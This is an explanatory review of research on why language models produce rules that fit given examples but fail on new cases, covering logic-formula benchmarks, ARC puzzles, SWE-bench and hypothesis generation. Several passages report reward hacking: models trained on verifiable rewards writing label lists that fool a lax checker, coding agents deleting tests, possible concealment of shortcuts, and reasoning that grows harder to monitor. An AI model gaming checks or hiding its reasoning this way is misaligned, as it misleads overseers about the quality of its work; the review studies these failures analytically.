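One pattern for a planted formula in this task is

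∀y (R(x, y) → ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ P(z)))

which is true of x when every R-arrow from x leads to an object that has an S-arrow to an object with P. Models often replace a condition like this with something like

∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y))

which is true of x when at least one R-arrow from x leads to an object with P. The following world separates the two:

- Objects: a, b, c, d
- P: b, d
- R: (a, b), (b, a), (c, a), (c, b), (d, c)
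- S: (b, d), (c, b)

Only b and c have an S-arrow to an object with P, so the first formula requires all R-arrows from x to lead to b or c.

| Object | Its R-arrows lead to | "All" formula | "One" formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | yes | yes |
| b | a | no | no |
| c | a, b | **no** | **yes** |
| d | c | **yes** | **no** |

Both formulas fit the labels of a and b. Object c satisfies the "one" formula because it has one suitable neighbor, b, but its other neighbor, a, makes it fail the "all" formula. Object d satisfies the "all" formula but fails the "one" formula, because its only neighbor has a suitable S-arrow but lacks P.

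Batzoglou examined problems whose planted formula contains "for all", focusing on answers that were either invalid or more than 25 nodes longer than that formula. The only quantifier was "there is" in 81% of GPT-5.2's 74 such answers, 74% of Gemini 3's 88 and 70% of Grok 4's 81.

In one such problem, the planted formula required every S-arrow from x to lead to an object that has an S-arrow to an object with Q. GPT-5.2 answered with three alternatives joined by "or". The first was that x lacks P and has an S-arrow to an object with Q. The second was that x lacks P and has two particular kinds of R-neighbor. The third was that x has P, Q, an R-arrow to itself and an S-arrow to an object without Q. This answer was 46 nodes longer than the planted formula and still did not fit the examples.

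The success rates show the same pattern. The three models found a valid formula of acceptable length for 86% to 93% of problems when the planted formula had only "there is", but for only 15% to 25% when it had both quantifiers. However, the problems with both quantifiers appear to be almost exactly the 80 in the hard part of the task, where one quantifier sits inside another, so nesting could explain the drop.

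In the easier part of the task, which has no nesting, GPT-5.2 solved about 53% of the roughly 32 "for all" problems, Gemini 3 about 31% and Grok 4 about 56%, as calculated from the published totals. They solved 93%, 92% and 86% of the "there is" problems, respectively. "For all" therefore seems to be harder for these models even without nesting.

They may still be able to handle such conditions. Among the fully observed problems, Grok 4 solved 78% of those in which x appeared only in the "if" part of a "for all" condition, as in the example above, and 36% of the others.

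The link to brittle rules is also indirect, because a brittle rule fits the examples and most of these answers did not. Grok 4 gave no valid answers over the length limit in this task, so all 81 of its answers in the count above were invalid. Gemini 3 gave at most three such answers. GPT-5.2 gave 37 in the whole task, so at least half of its 74 answers in the count were invalid. Replacing "all" with "one" is a well-documented reason why models fail to find a rule, but it is unknown how often it produces a rule that fits the examples and fails on new ones.

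### Rewards for whatever the checker accepts

Developers train many recent models partly on problems whose answers a program can check. The program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the program accepts an answer that its designers did not want, training reinforces that answer too.

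*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in rule discovery, using SLR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that accounts for the labels.

In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A proper answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a model can also answer "train0 is eastbound", which only repeats a label from the prompt. If a program checks only whether the answer gives every train the right label, it accepts both answers.

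Helff and colleagues separate the two with a renaming test:

1. The model gives one answer to the original task.
2. A program checks whether the answer gives the right labels there.
3. The program gives every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1, for example. Colors and other properties stay the same, and so do the labels.
4. The program checks the same answer on the renamed task.

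The red-car rule passes both checks, but the list fails the second because no train is called train0 any more. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The table adds up the published counts. A genuine rule is one that passes the renaming test.

| Model | Lists, levels 1–10 | Lists, levels 11–20 | Genuine rules, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
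| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without this training | 0 | 0 | 0% to 14% |

All the lists came from models trained with automatically checked rewards. The eight other models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, never gave one, even though they failed most of the harder tasks and a list would have been easy to write.

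Lists were much more common on hard tasks. Helff and colleagues count 40 in the first ten levels and 458 in the last ten, although the rows of their table add up to 41 and 459. GPT-5 Nano wrote almost three quarters of the lists, but the other models together also wrote more on hard tasks, with 4 in the first ten levels and 128 in the last ten.

On the hardest 250 tasks, Nano found a genuine rule for 3% and gave a list for another 184 (about 74%). A checker that ignored names would have counted both as correct and scored Nano at about 77%, well above GPT-5's 50%.

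GPT-5 Mini also gave more lists at higher reasoning effort, with 0 at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the table). Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding shortcuts. That may be right, but most of the improvement from higher effort was genuine. In the harder half of the benchmark, the number of genuine rules rose from about 85 at low effort to about 295 at high effort.

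These comparisons are only moderate evidence that the rewards are responsible. OpenAI does not publish how it trained these models, so Helff and colleagues had to assume which ones were trained with rewards. Models with and without this training also differ in age and in how long they reason. Three of the eight rows for reward-trained models show no lists. A closer comparison is between Olmo 3 32B, which gave no lists, and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer and gave only 13 out of 1,000.

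The controlled training run is stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. The only difference was the reward, which came from the checker that looks only at labels for one copy and from the checker that renames the trains first for the other.

With the labels-only checker, the model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the labels-only score kept rising while the renaming score leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the stricter checker, the two scores stayed together throughout.

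The experiment shows that a lax checker can teach a model to give lists, and that closing the loophole can prevent this. But it covered only one small model and one benchmark, with a single run for each checker, and it cannot prove that OpenAI's models learned the habit in the same way.

### A list was never a rule

A list of labels and a brittle rule can both fit the given cases and fail on new ones, but for different reasons. A label such as "Train0 is eastbound" describes only a train in the examples, so a list of these labels can be right about a new train only if leaving it off the list happens to classify it correctly. "Exempt the objects with exactly one P-neighbor" is a generalization that also applies to new objects, and it could have been true of them but turned out to be false.

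| Answer | Cases in the prompt | Same cases, renamed | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of labels | fits | fails | fails |
| brittle rule | fits | fits | fails on at least one |
| sound rule | fits | fits | fits |

The renaming test cannot detect brittleness. Exception rules in *ABD* refer to objects only through P, Q, R and S, so renaming the objects changes nothing, and every brittle rule in the benchmark would pass.

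Long formulas that describe the offenders one at a time fall between a list and a sound rule. They work like a list, but they use properties instead of names, so they also pass the renaming test. Training plausibly encourages them in the same way. If a checker tests formulas only on the worlds in the prompt, a special-case formula earns as much reward as a sound rule, and only a check on new worlds could distinguish them.

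The experiment on trains did not test this. A version for *ABD* would train one copy of a model by rewarding rules that hold in the worlds it has seen, train another by rewarding rules that hold in fresh worlds, and compare how often their rules fail in new worlds. Reinforcement learning does not make brittle rules inevitable. DeepSeek also uses it to train its reasoning models, and 83.9% of the DeepSeek-Reasoner rules that fit the training worlds also held in the holdout worlds, about three times GPT-5.4's share.

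### Looking for confirmation

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fit. People tended to guess something like "even numbers increasing by two" and try triples such as 8, 10, 12. These always fit, because the rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who tried only triples that matched the guess would never learn that it was too narrow.

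Psychologists call this confirmation bias, but testing cases that match a guess is not always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that whether it is one depends on how the guess relates to the rule. Let H be the set of cases that match the guess and R the set of cases that fit the rule.

- If the guess is too narrow (H ⊂ R), every case in H is also in R. A test inside H always gets a yes, and only a case outside H that fits the rule can refute the guess.
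- If the guess is too broad (H ⊃ R), only a case inside H that does not fit the rule can refute it. A test outside H always gets a no, as the guess predicts.
- If the two sets overlap only partly, either kind of test can refute the guess.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's experiment into a game for language models, with categories of words in place of numbers. The model sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier. All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is the broader "animal", so the first guess is likely to be too narrow. On each turn, the model gives its current guess and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the model answers whether they fit. The model can submit a final answer at any point and continue if it is wrong, for up to 20 turns.

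Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%, and GPT-5 Nano won 12%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured how often a model's tests matched its own guess. The share was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, those with higher shares tended to win fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The pattern also appeared across all 1,200 games after accounting for differences between models. The estimated odds of winning when every test matched the model's guess were about a sixtieth of the odds when none did.

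Mistakes by the copy of the model that gave the feedback do not seem to explain the losses. A human annotator checked a sample of its replies from every game, and games with an error in the sample were about as likely to succeed as the others.

Trying to refute a guess probably helps in this game, because it is the only way the setup allows a model to discover that its guess is too narrow. An automated review found that, for almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns. But Bertolazzi and colleagues observed the models' strategies without changing them, so better models may simply be better both at trying to refute guesses and at winning. Refuting guesses also wasn't enough to come first, since GPT-OSS-20B did so in the highest share of its tests, 59%, but won fewer games than the two leaders.

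Lost games also contained more guesses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. This figure is high partly because lost games run for all 20 turns, which gives the model more chances to make a strange guess. Some of these guesses may be a sign that the model was running out of ideas, rather than the reason it lost.

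As in the game, a brittle exception rule in *ABD* is too narrow, because it misses an object that needs an exemption. Checking the rule against the training worlds again cannot reveal this, since it already fits them all. Yet that is the only check in the prompt, where the model is told to verify its formula in every world.

A model in *ABD* cannot ask about new worlds, but it could imagine some. For most of the defaults, though, any rule that exempts fewer objects than the safe rule has an imaginable counterexample, so a model that revised its rule to avoid every one would end up with the safe rule. Looking for counterexamples helps only if the model can also judge which ones are likely, and FalsifyBench does not measure that. The two benchmarks also test mostly different models, so there is no good way to check whether models that seek confirmation in FalsifyBench write more brittle rules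 in *ABD*.

### What happens before the answer

These studies look mainly at what models write, and the final formula does not show how the model arrived at it. The same brittle rule can come from a long search, a lucky first idea, or a pattern the model noticed in two worlds that happens to hold in the rest.

A model may propose a list of labels because it worked out in its reasoning that a list would pass, or because it has become more likely to produce lists. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that the renaming test cannot distinguish between these explanations. FalsifyBench comes closest to showing how a model arrives at a rule, because the model has to state a guess before every test. But a stated guess is also an output, and the model may have considered others that it didn't state.

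Confusion over the particular letters in the problems seems unlikely to explain the models' brittle rules. Batzoglou replaced every name in 30 INDUCTION problems, so that P became Foo and R became Blorp. Gemini 3 went from 12 correct answers to 10, and GPT-5.2 from 20 to 22. The sample is too small to exclude a modest effect, but the models clearly did not depend on the usual names.

Researchers could learn more about what causes brittle rules by giving a model the same *ABD* problem many times with different limits on its reasoning. If brittle rules come from searching through many candidates, more reasoning should produce more rules that fit the training worlds, and a larger share of those rules should fail on new worlds. If they come from hasty guesses, more reasoning should make that share smaller. When a model's reasoning is available as text, researchers could also count the formulas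 it tried before answering, although the text may not include every formula it considered.

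## The same failure in programs, puzzles and data

Most of the brittle rules described so far came from artificial worlds that a program generated around a planted rule. When language models write software, solve visual puzzles or look for patterns in data, their answers can also fit the examples and fail on new cases. Each field has different names for the parts of this problem.

| Task | Rule | Training case | Holdout case |
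|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | a program | a test the model can see | a hidden test |
| Grid puzzles | a program or sentence that turns one grid into another | a demonstration | a test grid |
| Labeled texts | a sentence about which texts get which label | a labeled text the model can see | a text kept back for testing |
| Measurements | an equation | a measurement inside the fitted range | a measurement outside it |

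### Programs that pass the visible tests

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. A model writes a code change, or patch, and hidden tests check whether it fixes the bug. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) adds automatically generated tests that the model can see. In 220 cases, the model's first patch failed these visible tests and the model tried to repair it. The repaired patch passed the visible tests in 22 cases, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests.

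The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. It also covers only patches that had already failed once, so it may overstate how often passing patches are wrong in general. Some of the visible tests may have been wrong, and a patch can fail because it satisfies a wrong test. When the model learned only whether its patch had passed, without seeing the tests, fewer patches passed the visible tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden ones as well.

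Seeing the tests can also help. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models gained 213 to 230 new passes when the prompt contained all the tests, and 175 to 193 when it contained only some of them. Models got most of the gain from seeing only some of the tests, presumably because tests also clarify what the program should do. The rest may come from fitting particular tests or from the extra information in them.

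A test used to select programs cannot expose faults in the ones that passed it. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) covers 1,964 attempts by language models at 41 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces. Of these attempts, 596 passed all the sample tests that the site publishes, so finding any remaining faults in them requires new tests.

Length seems to matter for programs as it did for formulas. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) surveys earlier work, including the benchmark SpecBench, where the gap between results on visible and hidden tests grows with the size of the code. It also describes EvalPlus, which added tests to two popular sets of programming problems and found substantially fewer correct solutions than the original tests had. The survey also covers ImpossibleBench, where the visible tests contradict the written description, so a program can pass only by a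 shortcut. Some coding agents deleted the tests, which is more like listing labels than proposing a brittle rule.

### Stated rules for grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a collection of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which show a grid before and after some change, and the solver must change a test grid in the same way. The usual score counts only the answer grid, so it does not reveal what rule the solver followed.

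In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection organized around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked for a rule in English as well as a grid. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fit the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that did not fit.

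In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by color, and removing the first two. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each color, and Gemini's rule relied on the order of those numbers. It fit every demonstration but gave the wrong grid for the test.

In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colors and chose the one with the second-lowest number. This rule happened to fit both the demonstrations and the test grid, so the answer counted as correct.

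The published percentages make it possible to work out how often each kind of rule came with a correct test grid.

| Model | Intended rules | Of these, correct grid | Unintended rules that fit | Of these, correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 275 | 96% | 137 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 221 | 95% | 105 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 276 | 77% | 70 | 36% |

All the rules in the table fit the demonstrations, but the unintended ones failed far more often on the test grid. 98% of o3's grids matched its stated rule, so errors in applying the rules do not explain the difference for o3. Claude's figures are lower partly because some of its grids were in the wrong format.

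Overall, 83% of o3's rules that fit the demonstrations came with a correct test grid. This is the nearest equivalent of conditional holdout validity, but there was only one holdout case per rule, compared with five in *ABD*.

Sorting the rules took some judgment. When four annotators classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on 85% on average. An unintended rule is not necessarily wrong, because the intended rule is only a reference point, like the planted rule in *ABD*. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule would also work on the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail on slightly different shapes.

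About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is not quite fair because people saw colored images and could not have used the number codes. The study also has no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

The number codes seem to affect the model's score as well as the rules it states. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles again. Its score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original collection, and from about 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But renaming the symbols in the *INDUCTION* benchmark made little difference. GPT-5.2 may have relied on the order of the numbers in ARC, or it may have seen many such grids written in digits in training.

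When the models received the puzzles as images, the opposite error became common. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%, often because it misread the image. A wrong answer on a new case therefore proves the stated rule wrong only if something more reliable than the model applied the rule.

### Programs for grid puzzles

A program is more reliable in this sense, because a computer applies it exactly as written. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models the demonstrations from 400 public ARC puzzles and asked them to write, for each puzzle, a Python program that would work on any grid of the same kind. Each program had to give the right output for the demonstrations, the original test grid and about 300 new grids. In a separate conversation, each model answered the puzzle in the usual way, by giving a single output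 grid. The models then did the same for 50 new puzzles that had never been public.

| Model | Public puzzles: correct grid | Public puzzles: correct program | New puzzles: correct grid | New puzzles: correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% | 45% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 31% | 14% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 57% | 24% | 6% |
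| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 65% | 17% | 10% |

Except for Kimi K2.5 on the public puzzles, every model produced a correct grid more often than a correct program. Some of this difference is expected, because a correct program must produce hundreds of correct grids rather than one. Most of the faulty programs (84% on the public puzzles) ran and returned at least one wrong grid, so coding errors were not the main problem. However, *PotARCin* does not separate the programs that fit every demonstration from those that did not, so the number of brittle programs is unknown.

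Passing is stronger evidence that a program is correct when it is tested on many fresh grids. A program that is wrong on 1% of grids has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent ones (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With five holdout cases, as in *ABD*, a rule that fails 45% of the time has about the same chance of passing (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A follow-up tested 20 of GPT-5.4's successful programs on up to 10,000 more grids each and found no failures.

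Models that wrote a correct program also sometimes failed other tasks based on the same rule. In separate conversations, they judged whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, invented pairs of their own, and worked backward from an output to an input. When a model had written a correct program but got one of these tasks wrong, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. In these cases, then, the models were usually not applying the rule they could write down.

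### Outside the range of the examples

The fresh grids in *PotARCin* closely resemble the demonstrations. On a second set that varies more widely, only about 3% of the programs were correct. In one puzzle, every demonstration is a 3 × 3 grid with one gray cell per row, whose position determines the row's new color. The second set includes wider grids, in which three regions replace the three columns. Nothing in the demonstrations suggests this extension, so a program that fails on it may still have captured the pattern.

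Equations have the same problem. The usual formula for the time a pendulum of length L takes to swing back and forth is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The width of the swing does not appear in it. For a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, the formula is off by about 0.2%, which a stopwatch would not reveal. At 90 degrees the true time is 18% longer.

If someone timed only small swings of a pendulum, a short equation would fit every measurement, and new measurements of small swings would keep confirming it. The error would show only in a test outside the fitted range. *ABD* includes no such test, and its brittle rules fail even on the kind of case they were meant for.

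### One test grid or ten

One test grid is not enough to tell a rule that always works from one that works half the time. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

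In about 70% of the puzzles, the model was right on some grids and wrong on others. A rule that covers only some cases would produce this pattern, but so would occasional slips in applying the right rule. The models gave only grids, so we can't tell from their answers which it was. Faulty puzzles are probably not the main reason, because the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and found that models could solve 69% of them. Their count could mean either that each of a puzzle's ten grids was solved by at least one model or that a single model solved all ten.

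They also tested whether more examples would help, using a small network with 18 million parameters. This network's weights change as it trains on the demonstrations, whereas a language model reads them in a prompt. With three demonstrations per puzzle, the network got 17.6% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, the figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%, higher than for any of the language models.

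This is close to the experiment that *ABD* lacks, and it suggests that too many rules fit three demonstrations, at least for this network. A language model that reads its examples in a prompt may not benefit as much from extra examples, since the models in *InductionBench* did worse when the prompt contained more than necessary.

### Patterns in labeled texts

In most real data, no simple rule fits every case. Headlines that arouse curiosity may get more clicks on average, but not every such headline does. Researchers therefore measure how often a rule predicts the right label on the training cases and whether this accuracy drops on new texts.

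In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four models with six methods of generating hypotheses on 194 datasets. Seven of the twelve subject areas use real data, such as fake hotel reviews and pairs of headlines. A model reads labeled texts and writes hypotheses such as "tweets that address the audience directly get more retweets". A model then uses these hypotheses to label new texts, including texts from a different source.

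For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the labeled texts. It scored 84.7% on new texts from the same source and 77.3% on texts from a different source. The best written hypotheses, from Qwen-2.5-72B, scored only 76.0% on the same source but did not drop on the different one, where they scored 78.0%. Like over-general exception rules, broad hypotheses in English may be robust because they make fewer precise claims that a new case could contradict.

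These scores also depend on which model applies the hypotheses. Hypotheses from GPT-4o-mini gave 75.3% accuracy when GPT-4o-mini applied them, but only 64.5% when Llama 3.1 70B did, which is lower than the 66.9% Llama scored with no hypotheses. A good score therefore depends on both the hypotheses and the model applying them, and part of it may come from what that model already knew.

To find out whether the hypotheses themselves are right, Liu and colleagues also created artificial data with planted hypotheses, such as "students with an A in math will be admitted". Their measure of success is

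discovery rate = (share of true features found) × (average correctness of the stated relationships)

If a model finds three of four features and another model rates its account of them at 0.8 on average, the rate is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. False hypotheses added to the list do not lower the rate. The best rate was 93.8% when a single feature determined the label, but 38.8% when the label depended on the most complex combinations of features. Reversing the hypotheses, so that students with an F in math were admitted, made the harder versions even harder. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

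Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, do not depend on any single hypothesis. A language model proposes rules and judges what each one implies for each text: +1 for one label, −1 for the other, or 0 if the rule does not apply. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then gives each rule a weight and combines them:

probability of the label = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Here z₁ is the judgment for the first rule, w₁ is its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The texts with the largest errors go back to the language model, which proposes more rules. At most ten rules are kept, chosen using a separate set of texts that is not used to fit the weights or for the final test.

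Averaged over six tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, this method was 73.5% accurate on the test texts. Accuracy was 70.8% when the language model received the same rules and made the decision itself, and 68.6% when it also saw the weights. In the headline task, the method gave a rule about urgency a weight of zero, in effect discarding it. But a useful weight shows only that a rule helps with prediction in combination with the others, not that it explains why people click. Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training texts, so the size of any drop from training to test is unknown.

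### Repairing a rule until it fits

When a rule fails on an example, the obvious response is to ask the model to revise it. Linlu Qiu and colleagues studied this approach in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023). In their method, a language model proposes rules, a test on the examples selects the best one, and the model revises that rule using the examples it gets wrong.

*HypoBench* compares this repair method with a simpler one, in which the model proposes its hypotheses in a single step. On real texts from a different source, the simpler method averaged 67.6% across the four models and the repair method 67.5%. Repair helped two of the models, hurt one and made almost no difference to the other. It may work better on puzzles that have a perfect rule.

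*Numberwang*, a small pilot experiment with transcripts from December 2024, shows one way repair can go wrong. Eleven models tried to discover ten hidden rules about lists of numbers by proposing lists and learning whether each one fit. On average, the models found 11% of the rules. When a list contradicted a model's guess, the model sometimes added a special case instead of giving up the guess. A special case makes the rule fit the latest example without making it any more likely to fit the next. Some of the repaired patches in SWE-bench may have passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones in the same way.

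### How far models have come

Models have improved quickly at these tasks. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 was far behind people on ConceptARC. Two years later, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles in text form, compared with 73% for people. Beger and colleagues write in *PotARCin* that reasoning models have since come close to the maximum score on the original ARC collection, which led to the harder ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

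These scores count right answers, but a model that usually relied on brittle rules could not reach the highest of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89% of the public puzzles in *PotARCin* right. If its unintended rules failed as often as o3's did, about 45% of the time, they could account for at most about 24% of its answers, because a larger share would have produced more mistakes than it made. This limit is rough, since the model may have seen the public puzzles in training and its unintended rules may fail less often than o3's. On the new puzzles, where the best score was 64%, the same calculation gives a limit of about 80%, which rules out very little. Counting the unintended rules directly would require the model to state its rules and someone to test them on many more grids than the one or two that come with each puzzle.

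## When a model's explanation deserves trust

People who act on a model's explanation rarely have the time or the data for that kind of count. They tend to reason like this instead:

1. The explanation accounts for every case seen so far.
2. It is clear and plausible.
3. A clear, plausible explanation that accounts for every case seen so far will usually account for the next one.
4. So this explanation will probably account for the next case.

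Anyone can check premises 1 and 2 by reading the explanation and the cases. Premise 3, about how such explanations have fared on new cases, is sometimes false. In the contrastive task of the INDUCTION benchmark, models gave short, readable formulas that met every condition in the prompt, but even the best model's short formulas matched only 16.7% of new worlds. Short rules did much better in *ABD*, though how much better depended on the model. People can't tell which of these situations they are in by rereading the rule.

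Plausibility can be good evidence when it draws on knowledge from outside the cases. If several patients with a rash all ate peanuts on a Tuesday, a doctor will suspect the peanuts rather than the Tuesday, because many other people have reacted to peanuts. That background knowledge works like a large set of extra cases. Batzoglou's problems provide no such knowledge, because P and R don't stand for anything. A new field of research may also have little of it.

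### A clear sentence about a different rule

Clarity is weaker evidence than plausibility. In *ABD*, each model gives a one-sentence description with its formula, such as "Objects with P but not Q are abnormal", but the description does not count toward the score. A model could describe a brittle rule clearly, or a sound rule wrongly, without affecting its score.

People also write descriptions that don't match the formula. The *ABD* preprint attributes the failure of one of GPT-5.2's rules to its requirement that x has "exactly one R-related P-element". But the formula requires x to have exactly one R-arrow in total, and that arrow must lead to an object with P. If an object has two R-arrows and only one leads to an object with P, it fits the English description but the formula does not exempt it, so someone who relied on the English would wrongly predict an exemption.

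Formal notation can also make an answer look more general than it is. Some of the lists that Helff and colleagues found in the train problems are easy to recognize because they name one train after another. But in one problem, GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. This looks like a rule because it has a variable for the train and a condition on its cars, but it is still a list and fails once the cars are renamed. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. A single example is weak evidence for that, since GPT-5 may only have been trying to give a list in the required format.

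### Generalization, content and faithfulness

Someone who asks whether to trust an explanation may mean any of these:

- *Generalization:* Does it hold for new cases?
- *Content:* Does it exclude anything, or would it fit whatever happened?
- *Faithfulness:* Does it describe how the model reached its answer?

An explanation can generalize and still have little content, or the reverse. The safe rule α = φ generalizes perfectly, but it has almost no content because it leaves most defaults with nothing to apply to. Gemini 3's rule about objects with exactly one P-neighbor had content but failed in three of five new worlds.

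Suppose a model answers that 4,581 is divisible by 9 because its digits add up to 18. The explanation generalizes, since the digit test works for every whole number, and it has content, since it excludes most numbers. But the model may have found the answer in some other way and added the textbook explanation afterward, in which case the explanation is not faithful.

A model can also follow the rule it states and still fail on a new example. In the ConceptARC study, 98% of o3's grids matched the rule it stated, so it probably followed many of those rules. When o3's rule fit the demonstrations in an unintended way, its test grid was wrong 45% of the time.

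Which of these properties an explanation needs depends on its use. Someone who wants to know which numbers are divisible by 9 needs a rule that generalizes and has content, and can ignore how the model came up with it. Predicting what the model will do next, or finding out why it rejected a loan application, requires a faithful explanation.

*ABD* does not measure faithfulness, because its prompts tell models to reason internally and print only the answer, which leaves no account of the reasoning to test. Even a printed account would be incomplete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning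 internally, reading their explanations becomes a worse way to find out how they reached an answer.

### What five passes are worth

Fresh cases test generalization directly, but it takes many of them to establish much about one rule. If a rule fails in a fraction f of worlds, it passes n independent worlds with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n passes in a row leave open at 95% confidence:

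f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes, with no failures | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

A rule that passes all five holdout worlds in *ABD* could therefore fail in 40% of new worlds. To rule out a failure rate above 5%, a tester needs 59 passes with no failures, or 93 worlds with at most one failure.

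The 95% means that a rule with a failure rate above 45% would pass all five worlds less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a passing rule is sound, which also depends on what share of the rules were sound to begin with. Suppose half of a model's rules are sound and the other half each fail in 20% of worlds. Then about 75% of the rules that pass five worlds are sound, rising to about 99% of those that pass 20.

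Five holdout worlds per problem are more useful for comparing models than for judging one rule. GPT-5.4 had 509 rules that fit the training worlds and could be tested on holdout worlds, for a total of about 2,500 tests. Batzoglou also resampled the problems 2,000 times to check how much the results depended on the benchmark's choice of problems, and GPT-5.4 remained a clear outlier. This track record gives a reasonable first estimate of how likely the model's next rule is to hold on the same kind of problem, but it can't show which of the model's rules are sound and which are brittle.

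All these figures hold only if future worlds resemble the tested ones. Someone who timed 299 small swings of a pendulum would still not know how long a wide swing takes.

### What other checks catch

We can test a rule in ways other than trying it on fresh cases. The table shows four checks applied to five possible answers to a problem with default T2. Under T2, an object with an R-arrow to an object with P normally has an S-arrow to an object with Q.

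| Answer | Fresh worlds | Every possible world | Renamed objects | Limit of 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of exempt objects by name | usually fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Gemini 3's exactly-one-neighbor rule (22 nodes) | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Gemini 3's rule that never exempts objects with P (12 nodes) | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| The safe rule α = φ (8 nodes) | passes | passes | passes | passes |
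| A planted rule that exempts fewer objects than φ | passes | fails | passes | depends on the rule |

The safe rule passes every check, although it is the least informative of the five answers. The checks don't measure how informative a rule is, so a tester also has to count needless exemptions, as Batzoglou does with the gap.

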